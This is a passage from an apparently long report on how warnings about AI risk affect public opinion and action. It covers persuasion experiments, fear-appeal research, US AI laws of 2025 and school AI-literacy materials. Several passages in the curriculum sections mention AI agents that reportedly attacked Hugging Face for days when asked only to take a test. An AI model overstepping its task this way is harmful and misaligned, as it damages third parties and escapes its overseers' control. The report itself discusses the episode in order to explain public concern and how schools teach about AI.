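Studies of persuasion on other subjects differ on how long the effects last. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) had Americans read newspaper opinion pieces on political issues, and found that their views shifted by about half a point on a seven-point scale for at least a month. Gerber and colleagues (2011) tested television advertisements during a campaign for governor of Texas, and found a strong effect on voters that faded quickly. A talk or a long article may have more in common with an opinion piece, since all three give people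 reasons they can remember. The effect of an advertisement shown to millions of people for a few seconds seems more likely to fade.

In polls, the share of Americans who said AI was advancing too fast barely rose between February and September 2026, despite many warnings over the summer. If each warning had moved people as far as the experiments suggest, and the change had lasted, we might expect a larger rise. But most people who could be persuaded may have already agreed, or optimistic messages may have cancelled out some of the warnings.

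### What can be compared

Expressing each change as a share of its scale makes some of these results comparable. For example, a fall of 0.80 on a scale from 1 to 7 is 13% of the range. The table includes Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines.

| What people read or heard | What they rated | Change as a share of the scale | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five headlines about extinction | Whether AI could cause a catastrophe | 6% to 7% | People who read no headlines |
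| An article on everyday risks | AI's effect on jobs, health care and other parts of life | 13% | People who read only a definition |
| Seven or eight pages of warnings | AI's effect on society | 10% | The same people beforehand |
| A talk and discussion at Harvard | Chance of extinction or permanent loss of power | 6% | The same people beforehand |
| A news article or video | Chance of extinction within a century | 7% | The same people beforehand |

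All the changes are fairly small and go in the same direction. They suggest that a warning about AI, including one about extinction, usually makes people somewhat more worried for at least a few minutes. This counts against the claim that most people simply dismiss talk of extinction.

The table can't show which warning works best, because each experiment asked a different question and some answers are easier to shift than others. People may have no firm view on AI's effect on society, whereas someone who already puts the chance of extinction at 50% has less room to raise that estimate. The article on everyday risks ranks first, but it might have done no better than the headlines if both groups had answered the same question. The experiments also differed in audience, year and reading time.

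The MaxDiff survey and Wilson's study don't belong in the table because neither measured opinions before and after reading or compared readers with people who read nothing. The surveys in FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement* (2026) had control groups, but they mostly measured how well people understood AI, so a larger effect wouldn't mean that people had become more concerned.

These results also don't settle the disagreement between MIRI and Seismic. To settle it, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read an article about jobs, an article about extinction, or nothing, and then ask them all about the same law. Hoes and Gilardi came closest, but they report how people rated the risks, not their views on a law. A good experiment would also test whether readers had understood the article, and would question them again a month later.

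The study would have to be large. If the two articles differ in their effect by 0.1 points on a five-point scale, and the standard deviation is 1.1, the rule of thumb requires about 1,900 people for each article, or about 5,800 in total with the control group. Wilson paid roughly $1.60 per person for a three-minute survey. At that rate, questioning everyone twice would cost less than $20,000, a tiny fraction of what ControlAI hopes to spend on advertising.

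## Whether concern about AI risk leads to action

A mother who comes home from a talk more worried about AI may write to her representative, check what her son is doing on his phone, or switch on the television to take her mind off it. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a review of experiments with frightening road safety messages, quotes the psychologists Schwarz and Clore, who argue that a frightened person might sell shares, check the forecast or run away, and that we can't tell which from the fear alone.

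Individuals also have less reason to act on AI risk than on many other dangers. A driver who slows down is safer at once, but a voter who spends half an hour writing a letter about AI will almost certainly not change the law on her own, and any change would also protect neighbours who wrote nothing. She may be worried and still sensibly leave it to others.

### Reducing the danger or reducing the fear

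A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat. Its success depends partly on *efficacy*, the belief that an action would work (*response efficacy*) and that one can take it (*self-efficacy*). For a tetanus vaccine, these are the beliefs that the vaccine prevents tetanus and that one can get to the clinic.

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte combined these ideas in the *extended parallel process model*. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* describes the two ways in which it expects people to respond to a serious threat. The whole process runs as follows:

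1. The listener judges how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems minor or remote, she loses interest.
2. If it seems serious, she becomes afraid and considers whether she could do anything that would work.
3. If she thinks she could, she tries to reduce the danger, for example by getting vaccinated. Witte called this *danger control*.
4. If she thinks she couldn't, she tries to reduce her fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message. This is *fear control*.

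*Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example of drivers who feel unable to follow the advice to stop texting. They may persuade themselves that they can text safely, and carry on.

Ron Theusch, the truck driver who said he could do nothing to control AI, is at the fourth step. On this model, a more frightening talk would only give him more reason to think about something else. "Everyone dies" is about as serious a threat as anyone can imagine, so a speaker who says it and then takes questions without suggesting anything to do runs the risk Witte described.

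The model is easy to misuse because fear control and honest disagreement can look the same. A listener who calls AI takeover nonsense may be protecting himself from fear, or he may find the argument for it weak. The speaker usually can't tell which, and should answer the objection.

Warnings about everyday harms can also leave out what people can do about them. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) examines whether telling people about the risks of chatbots also makes them more confident about when to rely on one. A patient who reads that AI can make mistakes learns about the risk, but not which answers to check with a pharmacist.

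### Evidence from health and safety campaigns

Two large reviews have combined the experiments on fear appeals. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) covered 27,372 people in 248 groups, and measured attitudes, intentions and behaviour. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) covered 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, and left out attitudes. The reviews share an author and many of the same experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviews would be.

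Both express effects as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. A *d* of 0.29 means that the average person who got the frightening message was more in line with its advice than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

| Type of message | Review | Effect (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| All fear appeals | 2015 | 0.29 |
| With a statement about efficacy | 2015 | 0.43 |
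| Without one | 2015 | 0.21 |
| Asks people to do something once | 2015 | 0.43 |
| Asks people to do something repeatedly | 2015 | 0.21 |
| Says that the action works | 2022 | 0.35 |
| Doesn't say whether it works | 2022 | 0.18 |
| Says that people are able to do it | 2022 | 0.29 |
| Doesn't say whether they are able | 2022 | 0.31 |
| About cancer | 2022 | 0.55 |
| About the environment | 2022 | 0.06 |

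Fear appeals generally work, and they work better when the message also tells people they can do something effective about the threat (efficacy). Tannenbaum and colleagues found no type of message that backfired on average, even among those without efficacy. This counts against the strict version of Witte's model, in which fear without efficacy does harm. An earlier review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000), supports a milder version. It found the most defensive responses, such as avoidance, when strong fear came with low efficacy. Both results can be true, since a message may put off some people but persuade slightly more.

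The reassuring average may not apply to AI. A warning that doesn't say what people can do won't necessarily make them feel helpless, because they may already know. Smokers who hear only that smoking kills, for example, know that they could try to quit and that quitting would help. But few people have any idea what they could do about a superintelligent machine, so a speaker who doesn't address this may leave them feeling that they can't do anything.

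Bigsby and Albarracín's figures suggest that a speaker should concentrate on telling people that an action works, which made a clear difference, rather than that they can manage it, which made none. For a campaign on AI, an example of emails that changed a vote would therefore help more than "It only takes five minutes to email your representative." But the evidence separating the two kinds of efficacy is thin, because among experiments that varied both fear and efficacy, Bigsby and Albarracín found only one that varied the two kinds independently.

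Efficacy statements also have to be true. A doctor can honestly say that a vaccine prevents tetanus, but nobody can promise that a petition will prevent human extinction. A speaker could say, "One email won't settle this, but lawmakers do count them," and add that the vote on the bill is close only if it is.

The bottom two rows of the table are the most discouraging for campaigners. Protecting the environment, like controlling AI, depends on what many other people do, and messages about the environment barely changed intentions or behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues got a higher figure of 0.24 for the environment and society combined, perhaps because they included attitudes, which people can change without doing anything. However, the later review had only 11 environmental comparisons, and those experiments may have differed from the ones on cancer in other ways.

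Making a message more frightening seems to add little beyond a certain point. In 21 groups where researchers had compared moderate and high levels of fear, the difference in effect was −0.05, with a plausible range of −0.34 to 0.24. The reviewers also found no support for several predictions of terror management theory, including that messages mentioning death would have stronger effects after a delay. This is another reason not to base the case against talk of extinction on that theory.

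Most of these experiments concerned health, and many measured what people said they would do. In *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok found only six experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured actual behaviour. In those six, threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, as Witte had predicted.

### Fear, hope and support for regulation

Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, tested fear and hope in messages about AI. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or to be in a control group. All three articles said that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe, either through misuse or because people lost control of them. One article covered only the risks, another stressed promising work to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

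The frightening article raised people's estimates of the risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. On a scale from 1 to 7, its readers were a third as likely as the control group to call existential risk "extremely low", and 9% called it "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, that is about 27 people compared with 6. Readers also found the frightening article less credible than the others, which reduced its effect.

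She then asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines. All three articles increased support compared with the control group. Support was highest after the hopeful article, but its lead over the other two could be due to chance. An automatic summary on the forum where Johanna posted her results nevertheless says that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". With about 300 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more, so it also can't show that fear and hope work equally well.

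People who felt more afraid were more likely to support an agency, and so were those who thought regulation would be effective. Johanna concludes that believing regulation would be effective may matter even more than fear. This fits the reviews' finding about response efficacy, but she didn't randomly assign anyone to hold that belief, so some people may have favoured regulation first and then said it would be effective.

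The frightening article produced the most support for a six-month pause in developing certain AI systems, and people who felt hopeful were less likely to support one. That makes sense, because someone who has just read that researchers are making progress has less reason to want them to stop. Campaigners for an agency may therefore need a different message from campaigners for a pause, even if they agree about the danger.

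The closest measure of action was whether people planned to read more about AI risk or start a conversation about it in the next six months. Both the frightening and the hopeful article strengthened these intentions a little. Nobody checked whether the conversations took place. Each participant read one article once, and there was only one article for each emotion, so something else about the text could explain a difference. Johanna warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

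### What audiences did after two famous films

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City. Trippenbach and colleagues list it among films that mobilised the public. But when William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans just before and after the broadcast, they found little change in views on nuclear weapons policy. Most people already knew that nuclear war would be terrible, and many had been arguing about the film for weeks before it aired.

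President Reagan saw the 1983 film *The Day After* before it aired and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a whole class of nuclear missiles. But Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before 1983, and the treaty also depended on a new Soviet leader, so it is impossible to measure how much the film contributed.

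In research published in 2010, Jessica Nolan found that people who had just seen *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change, knew more about global warming, were more concerned about it and were more willing to cut their own emissions. In a second study, that willingness had not necessarily led to action a month later. Her results show why stated intentions are a poor measure of behaviour.

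In a study published in 2011, Grant Jacobsen examined whether the climate film *An Inconvenient Truth* led people to buy carbon offsets, which are payments to someone else to cut emissions to make up for one's own. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by 50% in American postcodes within ten miles of a cinema that showed it, relative to postcodes further away. There was little sign that the people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later. Few households bought offsets at all, so a 50% rise may not have been many people.

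Jacobsen's buyers took a single action that they believed would help, which matches the finding that fear appeals work better for one-off actions. A campaign on AI could similarly get a burst of emails after a powerful film, but have few people still writing a year later. An organisation that wants people to stay involved would have to find them something else to do before the feeling fades.

### What searches for "AI regulation" can show

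Viewers of a film may also look up its subject, and searches are much easier to count than letters. Trippenbach and colleagues use searches as evidence that everyday harms create political interest. Google searches for "AI regulation" rose from near zero in late August 2025, along with searches for "AI suicide", after news that the parents of Adam Raine were suing OpenAI over his death.

The same chart contains evidence against a simple link between stories of suicide and interest in regulation. Searches for "AI suicide" had jumped twice before, in April 2023 after the death of the man in Belgium and in October 2024 after news of Sewell Setzer's death. Searches for "AI regulation" didn't rise noticeably either time. If stories of suicide make people want regulation, something must have been different in 2025.

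In the same week, technology investors announced a large political fund to oppose strict AI laws, and 44 attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers) wrote to AI companies about child safety. Either event could have prompted people to search Google. The attorneys general were reacting to earlier reports about chatbots and children, so the Raine case was part of a wider story about the same concern.

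The Google Trends data are good evidence that the public noticed the Raine case, but only weak evidence that people wanted a law. They don't show who was searching or why, so a lobbyist looking for ways to defeat a bill counts the same as a parent who wants it passed. Google Trends also shows each term's share of all searches rather than the number of searches, on a scale where the highest point on the chart is 100. A term can therefore look close to zero just because another term on the same chart had a much higher peak. The data end in September 2025, too soon to show whether the interest lasted.

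### From chatbots to catastrophe

Trippenbach and colleagues expect support for action on familiar harms to grow into support for laws on catastrophic risk. They call this pathway plausible but not automatic, and they don't test it.

Some psychological evidence suggests that agreeing to one request makes people more likely to agree to another. In an experiment published in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly sign about safe driving on their lawns. Of those asked with no earlier request, 17% agreed. Among people who had earlier accepted a small sign about safe driving, 76% agreed, as did almost half of those who had signed a petition to keep California beautiful. The petition had nothing to do with driving, so the result gives some reason to hope that a parent worried about chatbots will later support a law on AI takeover. But the groups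 were tiny, and later experiments of this kind have found much smaller effects on average. Agreeing to one request can also make people less likely to agree to another, because they feel they have done their part.

A campaign could test this on its own mailing list by inviting a random half of its members to sign a petition about chatbots and children. A month later, it could ask all members to write in support of a law on catastrophic risk and count the letters from each half.

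In the meantime, recent American laws offer a rougher test. The table compares five decisions from 2025.

| Decision | Main concern | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act (legislature passed it in June, governor signed it in December) | Catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI | Requires safety plans and reports of serious incidents |
| US Senate vote (July) | Children, artists and the rights of states | Removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws |
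| California's SB 53 (September) | Catastrophes caused by the most powerful AI | Requires published safety plans and incident reports, and protects whistleblowers |
| California's SB 243 (October) | Chatbots and young people | Requires a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and lets injured users sue |
| President Trump's order on state AI laws (December) | Different rules in different states | Told officials to challenge state laws and to draft a federal replacement |

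SB 243 is the clearest case of a familiar harm leading to a law. Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, campaigned for it, and the news about Adam Raine broke during its last weeks in the legislature. Public pressure very probably helped it pass. Even so, several children's groups withdrew their support because they thought late changes had weakened the bill, and the governor vetoed a stricter bill on children and chatbots the same day he signed SB 243.

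The law also contains little that would help against a catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues hoped that cases of suicide would lead to broader measures. SB 243 includes a right to sue and some reporting, but it doesn't require companies to test their systems before release or to have outsiders audit them.

The two laws on catastrophic risk began separately from the parents' campaign. SB 53 grew out of SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. After the veto he asked a group of experts for advice, and the new bill drew on their report. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act two months before the Raine case became news. Both laws passed while most voters still ranked AI below other problems.

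This counts against Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that mobilising people around everyday harms is "necessary". They could reply that both laws are fairly mild, since they mainly require companies to publish and report information, and that a government would need far more public support to force a company to stop building a dangerous system. That may be right, but if so, we can learn little from California's and New York's experience about whether a campaign on children could produce a strict law on catastrophic risk.

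The Senate vote is better evidence for their view. In the summer of 2025, Republican leaders wanted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which would have blocked the RAISE Act and SB 53 along with rules on chatbots. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee turned against a compromise, saying it could let technology companies keep exploiting children and artists, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban. State governors and attorneys general had also objected. People who were mostly concerned about children and artists thus helped protect laws on catastrophic risk as well. Speakers could use this vote as an honest example of pressure that worked.

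The December 2025 order shows how easily opponents can separate the two concerns. It directed officials to draft a federal law that would override many state AI laws but leave state child safety laws in place. If Congress passed such a law, California could keep SB 243 but lose SB 53. Parents who had joined a campaign to protect their children would then have no particular reason to object.

Some politicians do connect AI's harms to children with its other dangers. In the autumn of 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep AI companions away from minors, and another to have the government test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control. Lawmakers who learn about AI through one problem may be more willing to listen to concerns about another, even if voters never make the same connection.

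Campaigns in 2026 have mostly focused on separate concerns. In January, OpenAI and the children's group Common Sense Media merged their rival proposals for a public vote in California on chatbots and children. The joint proposal included independent audits, which SB 243 lacks, but the audits covered only risks to children. Opponents of data centres have talked about noise and electricity bills. The summer's calls to slow down the most powerful AI came after the attack on Hugging Face and warnings from people in the industry, and did not depend on an earlier campaign about chatbots.

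## What school curricula and teaching materials say about AI risk

Schools reach nearly every child, including those whose families would never sign a petition or go to a talk about AI. What pupils learn about AI there is mostly called *AI literacy*, the knowledge and judgement needed to understand, use, question and sometimes decline to use AI. The main materials cover present harms such as bias and false information in some detail, but they cover losing control of AI far less, and a few of their simplifications make that risk harder to understand.

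### What the OECD and European Union want pupils to learn

In June 2026, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, and the European Commission launched *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a framework for primary and secondary schools. It lists 19 competences in four areas: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. Each competence has a basic, an intermediate and an advanced level, with a classroom activity for each.

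Many of the activities deal with present harms. Pupils discuss why facial recognition works better for some groups than for others, and what happens when someone uses it to make decisions. They examine music that imitates a famous artist and ask who deserves the credit. Older or more advanced pupils look at how a chatbot's "streak" counts, character names and overly agreeable answers might keep people using it. Others research how data centres affect different communities.

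The introduction to *Lernende für das KI-Zeitalter befähigen* (2026), the German edition from the OECD and European Union, adds a page on AI companions, chatbots that act as friends. It cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of American teenagers had used one. It also covers the danger that pupils who leave their thinking to AI will hand in better work without learning more.

None of the 19 competences mentions losing control of AI, or people using it to cause a catastrophe such as a pandemic. The closest material is a lesson on self-driving cars, in which pupils watch videos and discuss when human judgement should override the software. The lesson assumes that a person will be able to override it, which Swoboda and colleagues question for systems much more capable than a car.

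Another competence is pupils' ability to notice when AI has effects that differ from the user's immediate goals. The example is a shopping tool that finds discounts by reading someone's browsing history. A teacher could also use it to discuss the agents that attacked Hugging Face when OpenAI had only asked them to take a test, so severe risk could be taught within the framework even though the framework doesn't include it.

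Pupils also learn to avoid phrases such as "AI thinks". According to the introduction, AI systems produce whatever is statistically likely to reach a goal or earn a reward, without awareness, understanding or intention. This helps to correct the picture of AI in films, but none of the competences covers the harm such a system can still do, so a pupil could easily conclude that software without intentions can't act against people's wishes.

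The introduction lists the need to demystify AI, which includes dealing with fears and false ideas about it, among the hurdles to making full use of AI's potential. Some fears are mistaken, but grouping fears with false ideas as a hurdle suggests that a worried pupil needs correcting. The Commission has aims besides pupils' safety. Roxana Mînzatu, its vice-president responsible for skills, called AI literacy essential for "Europe's competitiveness" as well as for democracy and social cohesion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU, OECD unveil AI literacy plan to redefine classrooms*.

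However, people who commented on the 2025 draft of the framework wanted more about well-being and pupils' control over their own choices, according to Rowe (2026) in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*, a post announcing the final version. The final version therefore accepts that refusing to use AI can be "a responsible and informed choice".

### Other frameworks and lessons

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published its own framework for students in 2024. One of its 12 competences, on human agency, comes closer to existential risk than anything in the OECD and European Union's list. It states that students should understand what it means for people to control AI and what could happen if they don't. That wording is broad enough that a teacher could use it for a lesson about AI takeover or about a university that lets a program choose its students.

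AI4K12 is an American project that two computing associations started in 2018 with money from the National Science Foundation. It organises AI teaching around five "big ideas". Four concern how AI works, for example how computers learn from data, and the fifth is AI's effect on society, including fairness and employment. The Day of AI, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started in 2022, provides free lessons for all school ages on topics such as deepfakes and using chatbots for schoolwork.

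The "AI safety" unit that Bowley described is part of Experience AI, a programme by Google DeepMind and the Raspberry Pi Foundation, a British educational charity. The foundation's *Educator guide AI safety* sets out three sessions that a school can teach in any order. Pupils watch a video and hold a discussion or do an activity without computers. In one activity, they read the terms and conditions of a fictional social media platform to find out what it does with people's data. In another, they pitch an AI product to an imaginary investor and must explain how they will handle data ethically.

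Every session begins by explaining what AI is, partly to correct the idea that it means "robots that will replace humans". The video on media literacy presents generative AI as ordinary software that takes an input and gives an output, and tells pupils that AI models do not "think or have motives of their own". This description works well for a program that writes a poem on request, but is less helpful for agents that spent days attacking a company although nobody had asked them to. A pupil who has learned that AI just turns inputs into outputs may decide that news of the attack is false, or that her teacher was wrong. The foundation could fix this by adding a sentence on how software can do harm without feelings or motives.

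Stanford Digital Education deliberately left severe risk out of its high school lessons on AI. Mike Taubman, a teacher who helped develop them, wanted pupils to concentrate on difficult problems that AI causes now, not the hypothetical apocalyptic scenarios that often dominate public discussion. His course covered false information, energy use, the working conditions of people who label data for AI, the influence of AI magnates and pupils' own job prospects. His case was reasonable when he piloted the lessons in 2024. But since the Hugging Face attack, AI acting outside human control is also a current problem, so it would now meet his own standard for inclusion.

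The table compares these materials with a United Arab Emirates (UAE) guide for parents, which Gulf News reported in *Parents urged to teach children to critically evaluate AI-generated information*.

| Material | For whom | Who made it and who paid | Present harms covered | Loss of control or catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD and European Union framework | Primary and secondary pupils | The OECD, the European Commission and CodeAI, an American non-profit; the EU paid part of the cost | Bias, false information, privacy, copyright, energy use, manipulative design | In none of the 19 competences |
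| Experience AI's "AI safety" unit | Ages 11 to 14 | Raspberry Pi Foundation and Google DeepMind; Google's charitable arm has funded the wider programme | Personal data, deepfakes, false information, bias | In none of the three session outlines |
| Stanford Digital Education's lessons | High school pupils | Stanford staff and school teachers; Google gave some pupils free access to its own course | False information, energy use, data workers' conditions, job loss, concentrated power | Left out in favour of current problems |
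| UAE parents' guide | Parents | UAE Ministry of Education | False information, bias, privacy, unsuitable content | Not among its eight risks |

### The UAE's eight risks

The UAE has taught AI as a subject in state schools, from kindergarten up, since the 2025–26 school year. In November 2026, the press reported that the country's education ministry had given parents a list of eight risks to children who use AI without guidance.

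The list is useful for testing a distinction that runs through all these materials, between risks of using AI and risks from AI development. A child faces a *risk of using AI* when she uses a tool, and she can reduce it by using the tool differently or not at all. A *risk from AI development* comes from what companies build and sell, and it can affect even a child who has never used a chatbot. Some risks are both. I classified the risks below using the ministry's descriptions, and readers could classify some of them differently.

 

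| The ministry's risk | Source of the risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate information | Use | The child can check the answer |
| Bias and discrimination | Both | A biased program can also judge a child who never uses AI |
| Unverified information | Use | The child accepts an answer without checking it |
| Poor decision-making | Use | The child relies on AI alone |
| Exposure of sensitive information | Use | The child types in personal data |
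| Unintentional disclosure | Use | The child reveals a secret in conversation |
| Data storage and third-party access | Both | The child shares a file, but the company decides who can read it |
| Unsafe or inappropriate results | Both | Careless use plays a part, but developers decide what a system will refuse to produce |

Five of the eight risks come from using AI, three come from both use and development, and none comes from development alone. That focus is reasonable in a guide for parents, who can teach a child to check a chatbot's answers but can't redesign the chatbot. But a family that sees only this list may think good habits are enough to avoid AI risk. The list leaves out job loss and attacks by AI agents, and careful habits don't protect people from either.

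As Gulf News reports it, the list also omits one risk of use, which is that children may become attached to chatbots. Many parents in Seismic's survey said this would worry them. Several of the listed items overlap. The risk of "unverified information" arises when a child believes "inaccurate information", and two of the privacy risks differ only in whether the child meant to share something.

### What evaluations have measured

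Providers have published much more about how many pupils they reach than about what those pupils learn. Stanford Digital Education reports that about 90 pupils at a school in Newark, New Jersey, tried its lessons, which took roughly ten hours of class time. Twenty-four of them also tried Google's AI Essentials, an online course that takes about eight hours. At a Los Angeles school, 22 pupils earned Google's certificate, and a second pilot in Niagara Falls had ten. A certificate shows that a pupil finished a course about using AI tools, but not whether she could explain why an AI system might be biased or would check its answers a month later.

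More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the draft of the OECD and European Union framework. Teachers were the largest group in the online survey, at 41%, and few respondents were young people or parents. The consultation shows that many teachers wanted such a framework, but it did not test whether pupils taught under it understand AI better. The Raspberry Pi Foundation asks teachers and pupils to fill in surveys about its lessons, but such surveys mostly measure satisfaction, and pupils can enjoy a lesson without remembering any of it.

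In a study connected with MIT, Helen Zhang and colleagues ran a workshop for a small group of American middle school pupils on how AI works, its ethics and its effect on careers, and measured what they understood. Afterwards, most of the pupils understood basic ideas such as how a system learns from labelled examples, and they could identify bias and suggest ways to reduce it. Nearly half described AI as something with personal and social consequences, not just a technical subject. The study had no comparison group, and a workshop with keen instructors may get better results than an ordinary teacher with an ordinary class. It also wasn't designed to test whether pupils could judge claims about severe risk.

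A convincing evaluation would be expensive. Pupils in the same class share a teacher and talk to each other, so 25 pupils from one class provide less information than 25 from different schools. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the number of pupils they need by

1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*

where *m* is the class size and *r* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes rather than within them. Suppose that *m* is 25 and *r* is 0.15. The multiplier is then 4.6. By the rule of thumb used for Wilson's study, detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation takes 256 people in each group. Multiplied by 4.6, that becomes nearly 1,200 pupils, or about 48 classes that take the lessons and 48 that don't. Testing pupils beforehand would reduce the number, but it would still be far larger than any of Stanford's pilots.

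### When AI companies pay for the lessons

Google DeepMind helped create Experience AI, and in 2024 Google's charitable arm announced about $10 million to spread the programme across Europe, the Middle East and Africa. In 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to fund a $23 million training academy run by the American Federation of Teachers, a union. CodeAI, called Code.org until recently, drafted the OECD and European Union framework and managed the project. It has received large donations from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

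Company influence can also be less direct. An employee of the computer maker Lenovo sat on the framework's expert group until March 2025. The framework's introduction relies on a Google survey for its claim that 88% of Europeans aged 13 to 15 use AI tools at least a few times a week, although it also cites official EU statistics showing heavy use among people aged 16 to 24.

These companies gain if pupils grow up using their products. They also gain if lessons present AI risk as something for users to manage, because a pupil who thinks checking her sources is the answer to false information may be less inclined to ask why a company released an unreliable product. A company would also find it awkward to pay for a lesson on whether anyone should be building its most powerful systems.

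The Raspberry Pi Foundation says the partnership is a strength because its education researchers can draw on the expertise of people who build AI. It also took advice on sensitive discussions from the PSHE Association, a British body for personal and health education. The American Federation of Teachers similarly argues that its academy puts teachers in charge of how AI enters classrooms, and that companies would otherwise decide this without them. Schools have little money for new materials, so without free lessons from companies they would often have no lessons on AI.

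Experience AI's content partly supports this defence. Pupils discuss why their data is valuable to companies and what safeguards those companies should provide, then list what they expect from developers. A lesson written only to protect Google would probably leave these questions out. Stanford's lessons go further by covering the influence of AI magnates, even though pupils can take them alongside a Google course.

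Company money also cannot fully explain why severe risk is missing. The UAE ministry left it out, and so did Taubman, who was willing to criticise the industry. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction, which treats the risk more seriously than the AI safety lessons his company helped to make.

Another reason may be that a fairly small group of people writes much of this material. Victor Lee of Stanford sat on the OECD and European Union's expert group and directs CRAFT, a Stanford collection of short AI lessons. Parth Sarin worked on both CRAFT and the Stanford Digital Education lessons. Similar choices in different materials therefore do not always reflect independent judgements about what children need.

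AI literacy may not create customers. Research published in 2025 by Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel found that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it, partly because it seemed magical to them. If that link is causal, lessons on how AI works could make pupils less eager to use it. A course on writing better prompts might well make them more eager, so the effect may depend on the kind of lesson a company pays for.

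### How material gets into schools

The OECD and European Union framework is not binding. It will probably influence teaching most through PISA, the OECD's international survey of 15-year-olds. PISA will assess "Media & AI Literacy" for the first time in 2029, and the framework contributes to that assessment, according to KI-Campus' *AI Literacy Framework published by OECD and the European Commission* (2026). Governments care about PISA because newspapers publish the results as a league table. After Germany did unexpectedly badly in the first round, published in 2001, its states agreed on national education standards within a few years. If the 2029 test follows the framework's 19 competences, it will give countries a reason to teach about bias but not about loss of control.

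In the United States, states and school districts decide what to teach. Thirty-seven states had guidance on AI for schools by August 2026, but guidance is usually weaker than a requirement, and much of it concerns cheating, privacy and which tools staff may use. That month, educators in Charleston, South Carolina, met to discuss bringing AI into the classroom. The Star's report on the meeting, *Schools are starting to teach AI literacy* (2026), says in its headline that for many schools this means "helping kids see chatbots' flaws". Teachers can easily show a class a chatbot inventing a fact, which they can't do with a loss of human control.

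Even willing teachers have to find time to teach AI. Lee expected few schools to manage a separate AI course because they have full timetables and no resources to teach it, according to Stanford HAI's *Bringing AI Literacy to High Schools* (2023). He and his colleagues met monthly with ten teachers of different subjects and designed short activities that fit into spare moments. In one activity, an English teacher plays a song and pupils guess which waveform represents it, which shows them that computers "see" music differently from people. Taubman fitted his lessons into an existing careers course. Commenters on the OECD and European Union's draft also wanted classroom-ready material instead of an extra subject.

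Ready-made lessons are more likely to bring AI risk into classrooms than good arguments for teaching it, because a teacher with 40 minutes to fill will use whatever she can find that comes with slides and a worksheet. Someone who wants schools to cover loss of control over AI would probably achieve more by writing one careful 40-minute lesson, matched to a competence such as deciding when human judgement should override a system, than by asking a ministry to add existential risk to the curriculum.

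### Lessons about severe risk

The material that covers severe risk in most depth is for older students. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published the textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* in 2024, and the centre offers it free online with a course. It sorts catastrophic risks into four causes. People may use AI maliciously, for example to design a biological weapon. Companies or countries may neglect safety as they race each other. Organisations may have accidents, as NASA did with the *Challenger* shuttle. Finally, people may lose control of the AI itself. A secondary school teacher could borrow this structure, since the first three causes have familiar historical parallels and only the last requires pupils to imagine software acting against people's wishes.

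Leaf, an organisation that runs online courses for academically strong older teenagers, offers one called *Dilemmas and Dangers in AI*. Students apply to take part, so they are likely to be interested already. The same course may not suit a compulsory class of 13-year-olds, some of whom will be bored and some frightened.

Schools should ask the same questions about these materials as about Google's. Much of the Center for AI Safety's money has come from donors who share its concerns, and the centre wants pupils to take its view seriously, though it has no product to sell them. A lesson based on its textbook would need to explain well why many researchers put the risk much lower, just as a lesson from an AI company needs to explain well what the company would prefer not to discuss.

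## How teachers can handle AI risk in class

Even with a good lesson plan, a teacher has to decide whether to mention human extinction to teenagers. In *Headlines Warn of an AI Apocalypse. How Should Schools Respond?*, Klein (2026) asked people who run or study American schools about this two weeks after Coxon's resignation, and they disagreed.

### Whether severe risk belongs in class

Justin Reich directs the Teaching Systems Lab at MIT, which studies how teachers learn. He told Klein that schools have plenty to discuss without speculating about the future, since pupils are already giving away private data, making deepfakes and letting chatbots think for them. He also distrusts warnings from the heads of AI companies, whom he considers dishonest, self-interested and bad at predicting.

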